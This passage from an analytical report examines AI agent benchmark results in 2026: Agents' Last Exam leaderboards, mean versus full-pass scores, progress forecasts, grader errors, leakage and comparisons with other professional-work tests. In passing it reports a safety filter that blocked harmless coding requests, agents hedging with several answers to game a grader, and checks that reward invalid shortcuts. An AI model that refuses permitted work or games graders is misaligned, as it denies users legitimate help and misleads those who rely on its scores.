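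The scores after June come from the archived v1 leaderboard hosted by Snorkel AI. Its heading lists 147 public tasks, but the percentages fit only a total of 152. Opus 5.5's 38.2% is 58 tasks out of 152, and no whole number out of 147 rounds to it. The release dates are based on There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which lists GPT-5.5's result on another test under April 23, and *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), which covered GPT-6 Astra as a new model on September 3.

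A result from October may also belong at the bottom of the table. Google DeepMind reported a full pass rate of 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon in the ALE-Claw harness, according to LLM Reference, a website that collects such figures. The entry has no version number, but 39.5% matches 60 tasks out of 152 and no whole number out of 122, so it is probably a v1 score and, if so, the highest one.

Scores rose on every tier. Opus 5.5 passed 53.7% of the Near-Term tasks, 32.7% of the Full-Spectrum tasks and 15.8% of the Last-Exam tasks, compared with 38.1%, 22.7% and zero for Codex with GPT-5.5 in June. On Last-Exam, the hardest tier, Opus 5.5 passed six of 38 tasks, while no agent in June had passed more than one. Some of that rise could be luck, because the group chose tasks for this tier partly because the agents of mid-2026 failed them, and a different agent will pass a few by chance. But luck doesn't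 explain the rise in the tier's mean score from 11.2 to 33.9. The v1.1 leaderboard isn't split by tier, so there is no later figure for the hardest tasks.

The June agents' scores have also risen. On the archived leaderboard, Codex with GPT-5.5 has a full pass rate of 26.6%, up from 24.0% in the paper, and Claude Code with Fable 5 has 25.7%, up from 22.0%. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 rose from 15.8% to 27.0%, a gain of 17 tasks with the same model. Reruns, different settings or repaired grading scripts could all have contributed. Comparing September's 38.2% with the paper's 24.0% therefore probably overstates the progress. Measured from 26.6%, the rise is 11.6 points instead of 14.2.

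Meanwhile, the price of a June-level score fell by more than 95%. Running Codex with GPT-5.5 on the whole set cost $602 by the leaderboard's estimate. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, passed 25.0% of the tasks in the same harness for $21, or about 55 cents for each task it fully passed. This drop may matter more than the new record to an employer with work that June's agents could already do.

### What the change to v1.1 did

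V1.1 was in use by October 23, when the Chinese company Moonshot reported a score on it. Six pairs of harness and model appear on both leaderboards at comparable settings.

| Harness and model | v1, of 152 tasks | v1.1, of 122 tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 52 (34.2%) | 52 (42.6%) | +8.4 |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 43 (28.3%) | 43 (35.2%) | +6.9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 (38.2%) | 53 (43.4%) | +5.2 |
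| Codex, MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 41 (27.0%) | 36 (29.5%) | +2.5 |
| Claude Code, MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 45 (29.6%) | 36 (29.5%) | −0.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5 (30.6%) | 37 (30.3%) | −0.3 |

Opus 5.5's pass rate rose 5.2 points from v1 to v1.1 even though it passed five fewer tasks, because v1.1 has fewer tasks. GPT-6 Astra's rose 8.4 points with the same number of passes. Comparing June's 24.0% with November's 45.9% therefore counts the effect of a smaller task set as progress.

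No single correction works for every agent, however. If v1.1 were v1 with 30 tasks removed and nothing else changed, GPT-6 Astra would have failed all 30 and the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed about nine, which is hard to believe. The group probably reran the agents and may also have replaced or repaired some tasks. The two MiniMax pairs and GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at a higher effort setting on v1.1, which makes their lack of improvement even stranger.

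Neither the Berkeley group nor Snorkel AI explains why the leaderboards use a smaller set of tasks. The planned rotation doesn't account for it, since that was supposed to replace retired tasks with private ones, and the total fell by a fifth. Broken graders, expired software licences and leaked answers are all possible reasons. The reason affects how to interpret the scores, because removing faulty tasks would make v1.1 more accurate, while removing tasks that were merely expensive to run could have made it easier.

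On v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon led in late November with 45.9%, ahead of Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro, both at 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. Snorkel AI has since ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 4 with 46.7%. So the best models from four companies are within about two tasks of each other.

The v1.1 record rose 4.1 points in a little over two months, from Opus 5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. That is about two points a month, slightly slower than on v1, but the gain amounts to only five tasks, so I wouldn't call it a slowdown yet. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index but only 3.5 points higher on ALE, so a jump on one test of paid work may not appear on another.

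### Launch figures that are mean scores

Much higher scores than these are circulating, and most of them are mean scores that aren't labeled as such. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it wrote that Sol "sets a new high of 53.6" on ALE and beat Fable 5 by 13.1 points (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT-5.6*). Both figures include partial credit. On full passes, Sol scored 30.6% and Fable 5 scored 22.0%, a lead of 8.6 points.

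Sol's lead over Fable 5 then shrank to 4.9 points, although Sol's score stayed the same. The results table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch post, again lists Sol at 53.6% but lists Fable 5 at 48.7%, which matches Fable 5's newer mean score on the leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra is listed at 59.3%, also a mean. OpenAI labels the neighbouring OSWorld 2.0 figure as a partial score but doesn't label the ALE figure that way. It also notes that each score is the best across all effort settings, so a customer using the default setting may get weaker results.

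Two other OpenAI figures are also best read as mean scores, not full pass rates. LLM Reference takes a score of 52.7% from the GPT-5.6 launch table. This must be a mean, because the three GPT-5.6 models had full pass rates of 28.0% to 30.6% on v1 and mean scores of 49.4 to 53.6. The 60.0% for GPT-6.1 Terra comes from an October chart that OpenAI labelled v1. It is almost certainly a mean, because no agent's full pass rate on v1 was close to that, and Terra's on v1.1 is 41.8%.

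Google DeepMind's 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon in October was a full pass rate, while the 75.8% in its November model card was an averaged score on v1.1, from a different harness. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though side by side they look like a near doubling in a month. Gemini 4 Carbon shows how much the two measures can differ for one model, with a mean score of 77.4 on the official v1.1 leaderboard and a full pass rate of 45.9%.

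LLM Reference makes this mistake itself. It shows a trend of +32.60 for ALE between October 23 and November 18, which is exactly the difference between Moonshot's 43.2%, a full pass rate, and Google DeepMind's 75.8%. The official v1.1 page also has a chart of the best result by harness, which shows 25% for Codex and 23% for ALE-Claw. Those are evidently old v1 results, since the main table on the same page lists 42.6% and 45.9% for the same harnesses.

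As of early December 2026, no full pass rate on either version of Agents' Last Exam (ALE) exceeds 47.5%, so any higher ALE score is a mean, covers only part of the test, or was published later.

### How much came from models, harnesses and settings

In the group's June comparison, the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of harness. Model choice also mostly mattered more in the later v1 results. Kimi K3 scored 28.3% in its maker's harness and 27.0% in Claude Code, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash scored 29.6% in Claude Code and 27.0% in Codex. Within Claude Code, Opus 4.7 scored 13.8% and Opus 5.5 scored 38.2%.

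A harness can improve without changing its name, though. OpenAI updated Codex together with GPT-6 Astra to speed up its use of the desktop. It also added an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work when a long job exceeds its memory. The cleanest comparison would test old and new models in the same unchanged harness. ALE-Claw comes closest, because the test's makers built it and have no model to sell. GPT-5.5 passed 23.0% of v1 in ALE-Claw, and Gemini 4 Argon apparently passed 39.5%. If the second figure is also from v1, better models can account for a gain of about 16 points without a company's own harness.

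Settings are a third influence on scores, and the ratio doesn't account for them. The Opus 4.8 rerun that raised its pass rate from 15.8% to 27.0% cost more than twice as much as the original run, so the model probably ran at a higher effort level. The 11.2-point gain is larger than the 7.2-point spread across harnesses running Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 30.3% of v1 in its normal configuration but only 5.7% of v1.1 with reasoning switched off. The differences look smaller among settings that people would actually choose. GPT-6.1 Terra's mean score in OpenAI's chart rose from 55.9 at low effort to 60.0 at the maximum.

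This means that agents available in June could already have achieved some of the gains recorded since then. If the group had run every agent at its best setting from the start, the first scores would have been higher and scores would have risen more slowly since.

### When the scores would reach 50% and 90%

The simplest projection extends a straight line, so that the pass rate gains the same number of points each month. A line fits badly near the top, because it runs past 100%. The usual alternative is to extend a straight line in log-odds,

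L = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the full pass rate as a fraction. L is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. When L rises steadily, the odds of a full pass grow by the same factor each month, and the pass rate follows an S-curve that is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 100%.

GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% and Opus 5.5 scored 38.2%, a gain of 0.67 in log-odds (from −1.15 to −0.48). If GPT-5.5 counts from its release on April 23 and Opus 5.5 from September 30, the gain took 160 days, or about 0.0042 a day. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, which is 2.68 above Opus 5.5. At the same rate, scores would reach 90% in about 638 more days, in late June 2028.

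Measuring the rise from June 5, when the group published its test of GPT-5.5, is just as defensible. The model was already six weeks old by then, whereas OpenAI had ALE scores for its later models on the day they came out. Using the test date makes progress look faster, because the same gain then took 117 days. One can also use the revised 26.6% as the starting score. The table combines these choices.

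| Starting point | 50%, straight line | 50%, log-odds | 90%, straight line | 90%, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.0%, by release date | Feb 2027 | Jan 2027 | May 2028 | June 2028 |
| 24.0%, by test date | Jan 2027 | Dec 2026 | Dec 2027 | Jan 2028 |
| 26.6%, by release date | March 2027 | Feb 2027 | Sept 2028 | Dec 2028 |
| 26.6%, by test date | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 | March 2028 | May 2028 |

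All the 50% dates fall within about three months of each other, because 38.2% is already close to 50%. The 90% dates range from December 2027 to December 2028. They also depend on the day in September assumed for Opus 5.5, and using September 15 instead of September 30 would make them two to three months earlier.

A year is still too narrow a range, since every row uses the same two agents. If the pass rate rose from 38.2% at the pace between the June test and GPT-5.6 Sol's launch in July, it would reach 90% in June 2027. At the pace between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, it would reach 90% in December 2028, a year and a half later. Both calculations use real records and assume a straight line.

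The data are too limited to show which pace to trust. Any curve with two adjustable numbers can fit two points exactly, and the few records in between are noisy. When Sun and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.5 three times, its mean score on each tier had a standard deviation of two to three points, while the last two records raised the overall pass rate by two and four points. Each record is also the highest score among a growing number of agents, so it partly reflects good luck. All the records lie between 24% and 40%, where a straight line and an S-curve look almost the same. The curves differ in what they imply about the last tenth of the tasks, and no agent has come near a 90% pass rate. If some tasks are faulty and can't be passed, agents might never reach that rate, whichever curve is right.

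The odds of a full pass on Agents' Last Exam (ALE) doubled about every four to seven months, compared with every 2.6 months on the Remote Labor Index. The projection that ALE scores would reach almost 90% by June 2027 assumed the faster pace, so it now looks too high. Scores have also already risen enough to disprove a forecast that they would stay near 25% for years.

Nobody will be able to check the v1 dates directly, because the v1 leaderboard is closed. The v1.1 set may also be replaced soon. Berkeley RDI plans to expand the full pool from 1,500 to 5,000 tasks by the end of 2026, and if it drew a new public set from that pool, new scores would again not be directly comparable with earlier ones. On v1.1, an agent must pass 61 tasks to score 50%, three more than GPT-6.2 Astra passed.

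### Why full passes can come late and then fast

A full pass requires an agent to get everything in a task right, so the full-pass rate can hide progress for a long time. If a task has 20 equally weighted checks and the agent passes each one independently with probability r, its mean score is r and its chance of a full pass is r²⁰.

| Reliability on each check | Mean score | Full pass rate |
|---|---|---|
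| 80% | 80 | 1% |
| 90% | 90 | 12% |
| 95% | 95 | 36% |
| 99% | 99 | 82% |

An agent whose mean score rises from 80% to 90% has halved its errors, but its full pass rate stays near zero. Going from 95% to 99% adds only four points to the mean score but more than doubles the full passes. Someone who watched only the pass rate would see little change for a long time and then a sudden jump, even though the agent's reliability had improved steadily.

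Mistakes on real ALE tasks evidently cluster, since an agent that understands a task gets most of it right, and one wrong number early on spoils everything computed from it. Opus 5.5 had a mean score of 83.9 on the Near-Term tier, which would give a full pass rate of 3% if each task had 20 independent checks, but the actual rate was 53.7%. Assuming three or four independent checks per task fits both scores better. With 3.5 checks, reliability of 80%, 95% and 99% per check would give full pass rates of about 46%, 84% and 97%. The full pass rate then rises much more gradually than with 20 checks, and much of that rise has already happened on the easier tasks.

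The sudden leap is therefore less likely for ALE as a whole than the 20-check example suggests, but it could still happen in fields whose tasks have many separate parts. Partial credit gives some idea of how close the failed tasks were to passing. On tasks they did not pass, Codex with GPT-5.5 earned an average of 25% of the credit on v1 in June, Opus 5.5 earned 40% on the same set, and Gemini 4 Carbon earned 58% on v1.1. A modest gain in reliability would quickly turn these failures into full passes if many of them are near misses, but not if the missing credit is for the part of the job that needs real expertise.

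### How fast agents learn during a task

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, measures how quickly agents improve while they work, whereas ALE measures what they hand in at the end of a run. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, formal mathematics, games and professional work, with a recorded average of 57.2 hours of human effort per task. Agents get at least 12 hours per task, compared with an average of roughly one hour on ALE, according to ByteDance Seed. During that time, they can submit work to a hidden judge, get scores or comments back, and try again.

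To compare generations of models, ByteDance Seed chose 18 tasks on which all the models started at around 7 points out of 100, which reduces the advantage of a model that already knew the answers. It measured learning speed as the points gained in the first two hours, averaged over three runs. GPT-5.5 learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex, which came out 221 days earlier. A line fitted to the top two models at each date shows learning speed doubling roughly every three months.

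A larger share of newer models' submissions beat the model's previous best, so their higher scores did not come only from submitting more often. In a separate trial on 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six fresh two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. Experience gained during the long run raised the score about seven points more than repeated fresh attempts did.

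The doubling time doesn't apply to ALE's pass rate, because it describes points gained with feedback, and ALE agents get no feedback from the grader before they finish. EdgeBench also leaves out tasks whose main difficulty is operating a graphical program, and only 19 of its 134 tasks are professional knowledge work. The trend can't last long in its present form either, because an agent that starts at 7 out of 100 can gain at most 93 points.

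EdgeBench does offer a useful warning about curve fitting. Averaged over all the tasks, an agent's score after t hours closely followed

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)^β),

where Smax is the ceiling, tmid is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and β sets how steep the rise is. This is the same S-curve as in the log-odds projection, with the logarithm of working time in place of the calendar. Fits to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour run to within one point. But three other S-curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39, and that was with roughly 38,000 hours of agent work to fit them to. The v1 records are five numbers.

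The feedback may matter more for forecasts of jobs than the doubling time. A manager usually sends a junior analyst's report back with comments, and the second draft is better. ALE tests only the first draft, so it may understate what an agent could produce with a reviewer. In most offices, though, an employee would have to write the comments that a hidden judge supplied on EdgeBench.

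## Whether a failed or passed task shows what it seems to

A pass or fail on ALE shows only whether the work met a grading script's checks. Some scripts probably reject good work, which makes agents look weaker than they are. But passes may overstate how well agents would do on real jobs, because newer models may have trained on the public tasks, which have been online since June, and because the instructions are more complete than those most clients give.

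### Gates and narrow tolerances

Most gates hardly affect the full pass rate, even though they look like the most obvious unfairness in the scoring. One missing file can remove the credit for everything else, but an agent that leaves out a required file would miss full credit with or without the gate. In that case the gate lowers only the mean score, as it did for the orchestral transcription that scored 0.

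Sun and colleagues use gates to deny credit to work that only looks right. In one visual effects task, the agent had to cut a bird out of green-screen footage, place it over a sky and match a reference frame. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 exported a plausible clip of a bird against a sky, but the composition didn't match the reference, and it scored 0. A client would also have rejected that clip, which justifies the zero. The same reasoning justifies a zero for most missing files, including the printed score in the transcription task.

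The defence is weaker when a gate checks something no client would ask for. The transcription task requires a screenshot of the notation program, which an orchestra would not need. An agent that delivered a perfect musical score without the screenshot would fail, so here the gate does lower the full pass rate. In one game task, the gate checks for an orange, sun-like circle in the corner of the window, as a sign that the agent used the right game engine.

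Narrow tolerances matter more for the full pass rate, because a single number outside the limit prevents a full pass. The 1% limit in the mould-filling task seems reasonable, because the agent gets the expert's mesh, material and settings, so a correct simulation should give nearly the same numbers. Strict matching is harder to defend in the X-ray task, where a competent radiologist would miss a full pass if they preferred the other reader's box on one of the nine X-rays.

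### How often graders are wrong

The best evidence on faulty graders comes from tests other than ALE. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five tests of web, office and desktop work had marked as failures. They did not audit ALE, but they list it among tests of desktop control and cite it as a test with a changing pool of tasks.

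Two AI models from different companies reviewed every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the grader wrongly rejected it. In another seven (4.7%), the task was broken. One broken task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In total, 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval roughly 10% to 22%). The rate ranged from 21.7% on two of the web tests to zero in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks records in business software.

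If 10.7% of Codex's failures in June were really passes, its full pass rate with GPT-5.5 would rise from 24.0% to

24.0 + 0.107 × 76.0 ≈ 32.1%.

The same correction would lift Claude Opus 5.5's September score from 38.2% to 44.8%. It raises both agents' scores considerably but changes the trend only slightly, narrowing the gap between them from 14.2 points to 12.7.

ALE's real error rate could be lower or higher. The reviews that tasks go through before admission should catch some faulty graders. But ALE's products are more complicated than a web form, which gives a grader more chances to reject a valid alternative. Some tasks also rely on outside websites that may change. For example, one task on Snorkel AI's v1.1 list starts by downloading lung cancer data from a public archive.

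Stricter grading can reject more good answers even when it works as intended. Mercor (2026), a company that tests AI on professional work, changed its grader to catch agents that hedge by giving several answers at once. The grader's false negative rate, the share of good answers it rejects, rose from 5.3% to 8.0%. Mercor accepted the increase because the new grader caught far more hedging.

AI judges add another source of error to the 6.8% of ALE workflows that use them. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, asked AI models whether recordings of people working at a computer matched the instructions. In one recording, the person drew a pentagon instead of the requested triangle, then followed the remaining instructions correctly. On the harder recordings, the best judge, GPT-5.5 in Codex, accepted 71.8% of the correct ones and rejected 90.0% of the incorrect ones. Qwen 3.6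 27B, a smaller model, accepted 93.8% of the correct ones but rejected only 61.5% of the incorrect ones. Scores can therefore be too low or too high, depending on the judge. ALE's judges have an easier job because they mostly answer narrow questions about a few images, whereas a recording in AgentHorizon typically has more than 100 steps.

### Safety filters and the time limit

Anthropic's safety filter lowered Claude Fable 5's score in June by sending about 35% of the tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Yixiao Huang, one of ALE's core authors, wrote that month that the team had confirmed the "downgrade" (Huang 2026). The effect on the overall score was probably small. The pass rate was 17.6% on the diverted tasks and 22.8% on the others. If Fable 5 had kept the diverted tasks and passed 22.8% of them too, its overall score would have been about 1.8 points higher.

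Testers disagree about how to count such cases. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. The first set is more useful to a customer who has Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

Filters can also change after a model's release. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back, here's what changed* reports that the re-released Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower on a software test because a new filter blocked harmless coding requests more often. Scores on professional services tasks hardly moved. A change in a model's ALE score may therefore come from its filter, and Sun and colleagues warn on their archived leaderboard that its Fable 5 figures may be too low for this reason.

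The five-hour limit explains even less of the June scores. It stopped 3.8% of all runs, but only 2.0% of those in Codex. Even if more time had turned all of those Codex runs into full passes, the pass rate would have risen by at most two percentage points. The actual increase would surely have been smaller, because most runs that finish in time also fail.

The limit could matter more for newer agents, which work longer. On the hardest tier, Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 1.1 hours per task, while Claude Code with Opus 5.5 averaged about 2.3 hours, long enough that some of its tasks may well run into the limit.

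### What a pass leaves out

ALE's reviewers make sure each task gives the agent enough information to finish. This makes the test fairer, but it also removes the part of a job where someone notices that the brief is incomplete and asks about it. In one animation task, the brief lists the 19 names the agent must give to the bones of the character's skeleton.

Requiring checkable results probably favours agents too. The group rejects or redesigns any task that could be graded only by asking a model whether the result looks right. Developers can train models much more easily on work with checkable results, so agents are probably better at such work than at work that takes equal skill but has no checkable result.

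A script can also pass work that a client would reject, because it checks only for the faults its author thought of. Dong and colleagues note that checks of the final product can reward an agent for an invalid shortcut, but their audit sampled only failures, so it can't measure how often this happens. To measure it on ALE, experts would have to examine the products that passed for faults the scripts don't check for. Without that, nobody can tell whether false passes offset the false failures.

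Partial credit overstates usefulness more clearly. In the animation task, the agent had to reproduce a body movement from a video of about 13.6 seconds. It delivered about four seconds and toned down the movement to avoid distorting the figure. It scored 0.43, although a studio would have had to redo the job.

### Which scores come from private tasks

A model can learn a public task because its developer trains on it deliberately, or because copies of it end up in training text collected from the web. Berkeley RDI's *Request access to ALE reference (ground-truth) data* forbids users to train on the answers, show them to an agent during a test or pass them on. Berkeley RDI logs who has access and can withdraw it. But anyone can see the rest of each public task, including its grading script, so a developer can find out what the script checks and train a model on similar work.

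Agents might also find answers during the test, because many tasks let them search the web. Dong and colleagues call this search-time contamination. But it isn't always cheating, because looking things up is part of some jobs, such as accounting. One ALE task, for example, asks for Apple's 2024 financial statements, which Apple has published.

The private pool is meant to guard against leakage, but it has so far done little to protect the published scores. Both leaderboard pages state that private tasks determine the official results, but their tables don't match this. The v1.1 page lists 122 public tasks as its basis, and Gemini 4 Carbon's 45.9% corresponds to 56 out of 122. The only reported result that includes private tasks is from Claude Code with Opus 4.7, which predates the tasks' public release.

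Leakage could have affected every score since June, by an unknown amount. The most useful check would be to run Opus 5.5 on the private tasks in the same harness. On the public tasks, it leads Opus 4.7 by 24.4 points. A similar lead on the private tasks would show that the gain is real, while a much smaller one would suggest that training on the public tasks, or on close copies, had inflated the public lead.

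The group's plan to swap in private tasks every six months would help, starting around December 2026. A model's score would be better evidence in the first weeks after each swap, before developers have had time to train on the new public tasks, than half a year later.

### How tasks entered the hardest tier

Sun and colleagues put tasks in the Last-Exam tier partly because agents had failed them. The results also suggest that the team re-sorted the tasks after seeing some agents pass.

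In the first version of the paper, the tier had 35 tasks, and seven of the models in the table below passed at least one of them in at least one run with the OpenClaw harness. On the archived leaderboard, the tier has 38 tasks and all seven models score zero. The table converts the percentages into numbers of tasks, some of which are fractions because they are averages over repeated runs.

| Model, in OpenClaw | Last-Exam passes, June | Last-Exam passes, later | Near-Term passes, June | Near-Term passes, later |
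|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 20.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 0 | 23 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | 0 | 12.3 | 13.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1 | 0 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 10.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 8 |

Meanwhile, the Near-Term tier grew from 59 tasks to 67. Five of the seven models gained as many passes there as they lost on the hardest tier, and the other two gained one more than they lost. Four other models had passed no tasks on the hardest tier in June, and their number of Near-Term passes did not change. The most likely explanation is that the group moved tasks the seven models had passed into the easier tier and filled the hardest tier with tasks they had failed.

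That is a sensible way to build a set of tasks for future agents, but it also pushes the scores of the agents whose results guided the sorting toward zero. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of 40 hard tasks. It passes about four, and the group moves them to another tier. The agent's score on the remaining 36 is now zero, although it would probably pass three or four of them if it tried again.

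Even without this selection, 38 tasks are too few to show that an agent can never do such work. If an agent's true pass rate is p and the tasks are a random sample, its chance of passing none of them is (1 − p)³⁸. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/38) ≈ 7.6%.

An agent that passed 0 of 38 tasks could have a true pass rate of up to about 8%, at 95% confidence. An agent that passed 1 of 38, as four did in the revised results, could have a rate of up to about 12%. The difference between those four agents and the ones at zero is therefore very weak evidence that the four are more capable.

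The tasks are not a random sample, so this limit doesn't strictly apply to hard professional work in general. The true rate could be even higher for agents whose failures helped decide which tasks went into the tier.

Later results for the same models support this caution. Claude Code with Fable 5 passed none of the 38 tasks in the revised paper but has three passes (7.9%) on the archived leaderboard, and its mean score on the tier rose from 5.2 to 16.5. Codex with GPT-5.5 went from no passes to one. Different settings or repaired graders may explain part of the change, but the earlier zero pass rates were not a fixed limit on what these models could do.

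### Whether the public tasks resemble the rest

Nearly all scores come from a tenth of the pool, so it matters whether that tenth is typical. The main evidence comes from Claude Code with Opus 4.7, whose pass rates by domain on the public set and on the full pool have a correlation of 0.89. Most domains had a higher pass rate in the full pool, where easier tasks make up a larger share.

Agents' Last Exam concludes that the public set "faithfully reflects" the difficulty of the full pool across domains. The correlation supports this for how the domains rank, but not for how high the scores are. If the pass rate in every domain were 20 points higher in the full pool, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. The share of tasks in the full pool that agents can do is probably somewhat higher than the public score.

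The correlation of 0.89 is also imprecise because it is based on only 13 domains, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.97. Some domains have very few public tasks (v1.1 has two in law and one in the social sciences), so a single pass can change a domain's rate greatly. The full pool also includes the public tasks, which raises the correlation slightly.

The check covers only one agent, Opus 4.7, which passed 13.2% of the public tasks. An agent that passes 40% would succeed on many tasks that Opus 4.7 failed, and the public set and the private pool could contain different shares of those tasks.

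## What other tests of paid work show

In autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on GDPval, 43.4% on ALE v1.1 and 12.0% on GDPx, which are all tests of professional work. Depending on which score they saw, a forecaster might think agents were close to doing most office work or had barely started.

The table compares ALE with five other tests. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives the top scores for GDPval and APEX-Agents, Kan and colleagues give the top score for GDPx, and Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* gives the top scores for OSWorld 2.0, ALE and MBABench.

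| Test | Work | Grading and what counts as success | Top score, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single deliverables from 44 occupations | Industry experts compare the product with another expert's; a win or tie counts | 88.3%, November (Mercor's own run) |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 240 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law | An AI judge; the answer must meet every criterion, about 4 per task | 84.2%, November |
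| ALE v1.1 | 122 tasks from 55 fields | Mostly code; full credit | 47.5%, December |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 computer workflows, median 1.6 hours for a person | Mostly code; every checkpoint, about 27 per task | 44.3%, December |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 high-value fields | All-or-nothing in law and finance | 19.3%, November 26 |
| MBABench 2.0 | 101 financial models in spreadsheets | Pass or fail per task | 15.8%, December |

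Mercor ran GDPval's public tasks itself, so human experts may not have judged the work behind its 88.3% score. The original paper, *GDPval*, reported that experts preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work or called it a tie 47.6% of the time in 2025, and the two figures may not be comparable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that OpenAI, which created GDPval, left it out of the launch.

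The 84.2% on APEX-Agents looks like a full pass rate, although Mercor calls the mean score its main measure. Eight of the nine top scores by profession in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* match a whole number out of 320, as they would if 80 tasks were run four times each and every run either passed or failed. If 84.2% is a full pass rate, it is comparable with the 68.6% that Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, reported for Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

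### The same models on different tests

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 88.3% | 86.7% | 86.6% |
| ALE v1.1 | 43.4% | 42.6% | – |
| Remote Labor Index | about 21% | about 21% | – |
| MBABench 2.0 | – | 15.8% | 7.9% |
| GDPx, at launch | 12.0% | 9.6% | 8.5% |

Scores within each row differ by at most eight points, while each model's scores differ by more than 75 points across the tests. Among the best models of one autumn, the score therefore depends far more on the test than on the model. Including weaker models would widen the gaps within rows, since the lowest of the 13 GDPx scores that Kan and colleagues listed at launch was 2.7%. (Snorkel AI lists the MBABench leader only as "Astra", presumably GPT-6 Astra.)

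A newer model can score lower than an older one without being worse, because the test has changed. GPT-5 scored 81% on Snorkel AI's *SnorkelFinance*, whose questions include finding the ratio of two balance-sheet items. On SnorkelFinance 2.0, where agents must gather evidence, analyse it and follow compliance rules, the best score is 25.1%, from Grok 4.6, a later model.

GDPx's score is low partly by design, as with ALE's hardest tier. Kan and colleagues discuss in their launch article what it takes to write finance and cybersecurity tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. A score of 12% on such tasks shows that difficult work remains in these fields, but not how much of their ordinary work is that difficult.

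High scores can also depend on which tasks a test contains. Mercor wrote 132 new tasks in the style of GDPval, and Opus 5.5 scored 75.8% on them, 12.5 points below its score on the public ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same model's score fell from 83.5% to 47.5%. Familiarity may explain some of the drop, since developers have had longer to train on the public tasks, but Mercor's tasks may also be harder. But Claude Opus 5's score rose from 52.0% to 61.0% on Mercor's additions to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic questions, so new tasks don't always lower scores.

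### Law and finance, tested several ways

Gemini 4 Argon's scores vary widely across tests of legal work, though they should be similar if the field of work explained the gaps. It passed 76.7% of the law tasks in APEX-Agents and 46.0% on SnorkelLegal, and it scored 27.4% on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 tasks written by lawyers. On GDPx's legal tasks, nearly every model scored zero at launch.

The main difference seems to be what the agent has to produce. Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* reports that 206 of its 240 tasks require a text answer and only 34 require a file. The answer to a legal question about a merger agreement can be hard to work out, but it is short. Harvey LAB grades finished memos and marked-up contracts, where an agent can make mistakes in many more places.

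Finance has an even larger gap. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* gave Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 76.67% in October. On MBABench 2.0, which also asks for financial models in spreadsheets, Fable 5.1 passed 7.9%. The two could be consistent if the first figure is an average over many checks and the second requires all of them. An agent that gets each of ten independent checks right 76.67% of the time would pass all ten in

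0.7667¹⁰ ≈ 7%

of cases. That is an illustration, since the two tests also differ in their tasks. The first MBABench judged formula quality and formatting as well as accuracy, according to PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLM agents struggle with complex finance spreadsheets*. A workbook with the right total typed in as a fixed number is no use to a banker who wants to change an assumption and see the total move.

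Agents' scores vary widely by type of task, even within one finance test. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, agents score above 70% on earnings analysis and general questions. They score 45–50% on adjusting figures and comparing companies, which require reconciling several documents, and in the low 20s on financial modelling. A single finance score therefore averages work that agents do fairly well with work they mostly fail.

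### How much strict grading takes away

Strict scoring is the easiest factor to isolate, because some tests score the same runs with and without partial credit. Claude Opus 5's best entry on OSWorld 2.0 scored 77.67% with partial credit but completed 44.33% of the workflows, a difference of 33 points. For Opus 5.5 on ALE v1.1, the difference is 28 points. On Finance Agent v2 it is only 11 to 13 points, perhaps because many of the questions have few parts.

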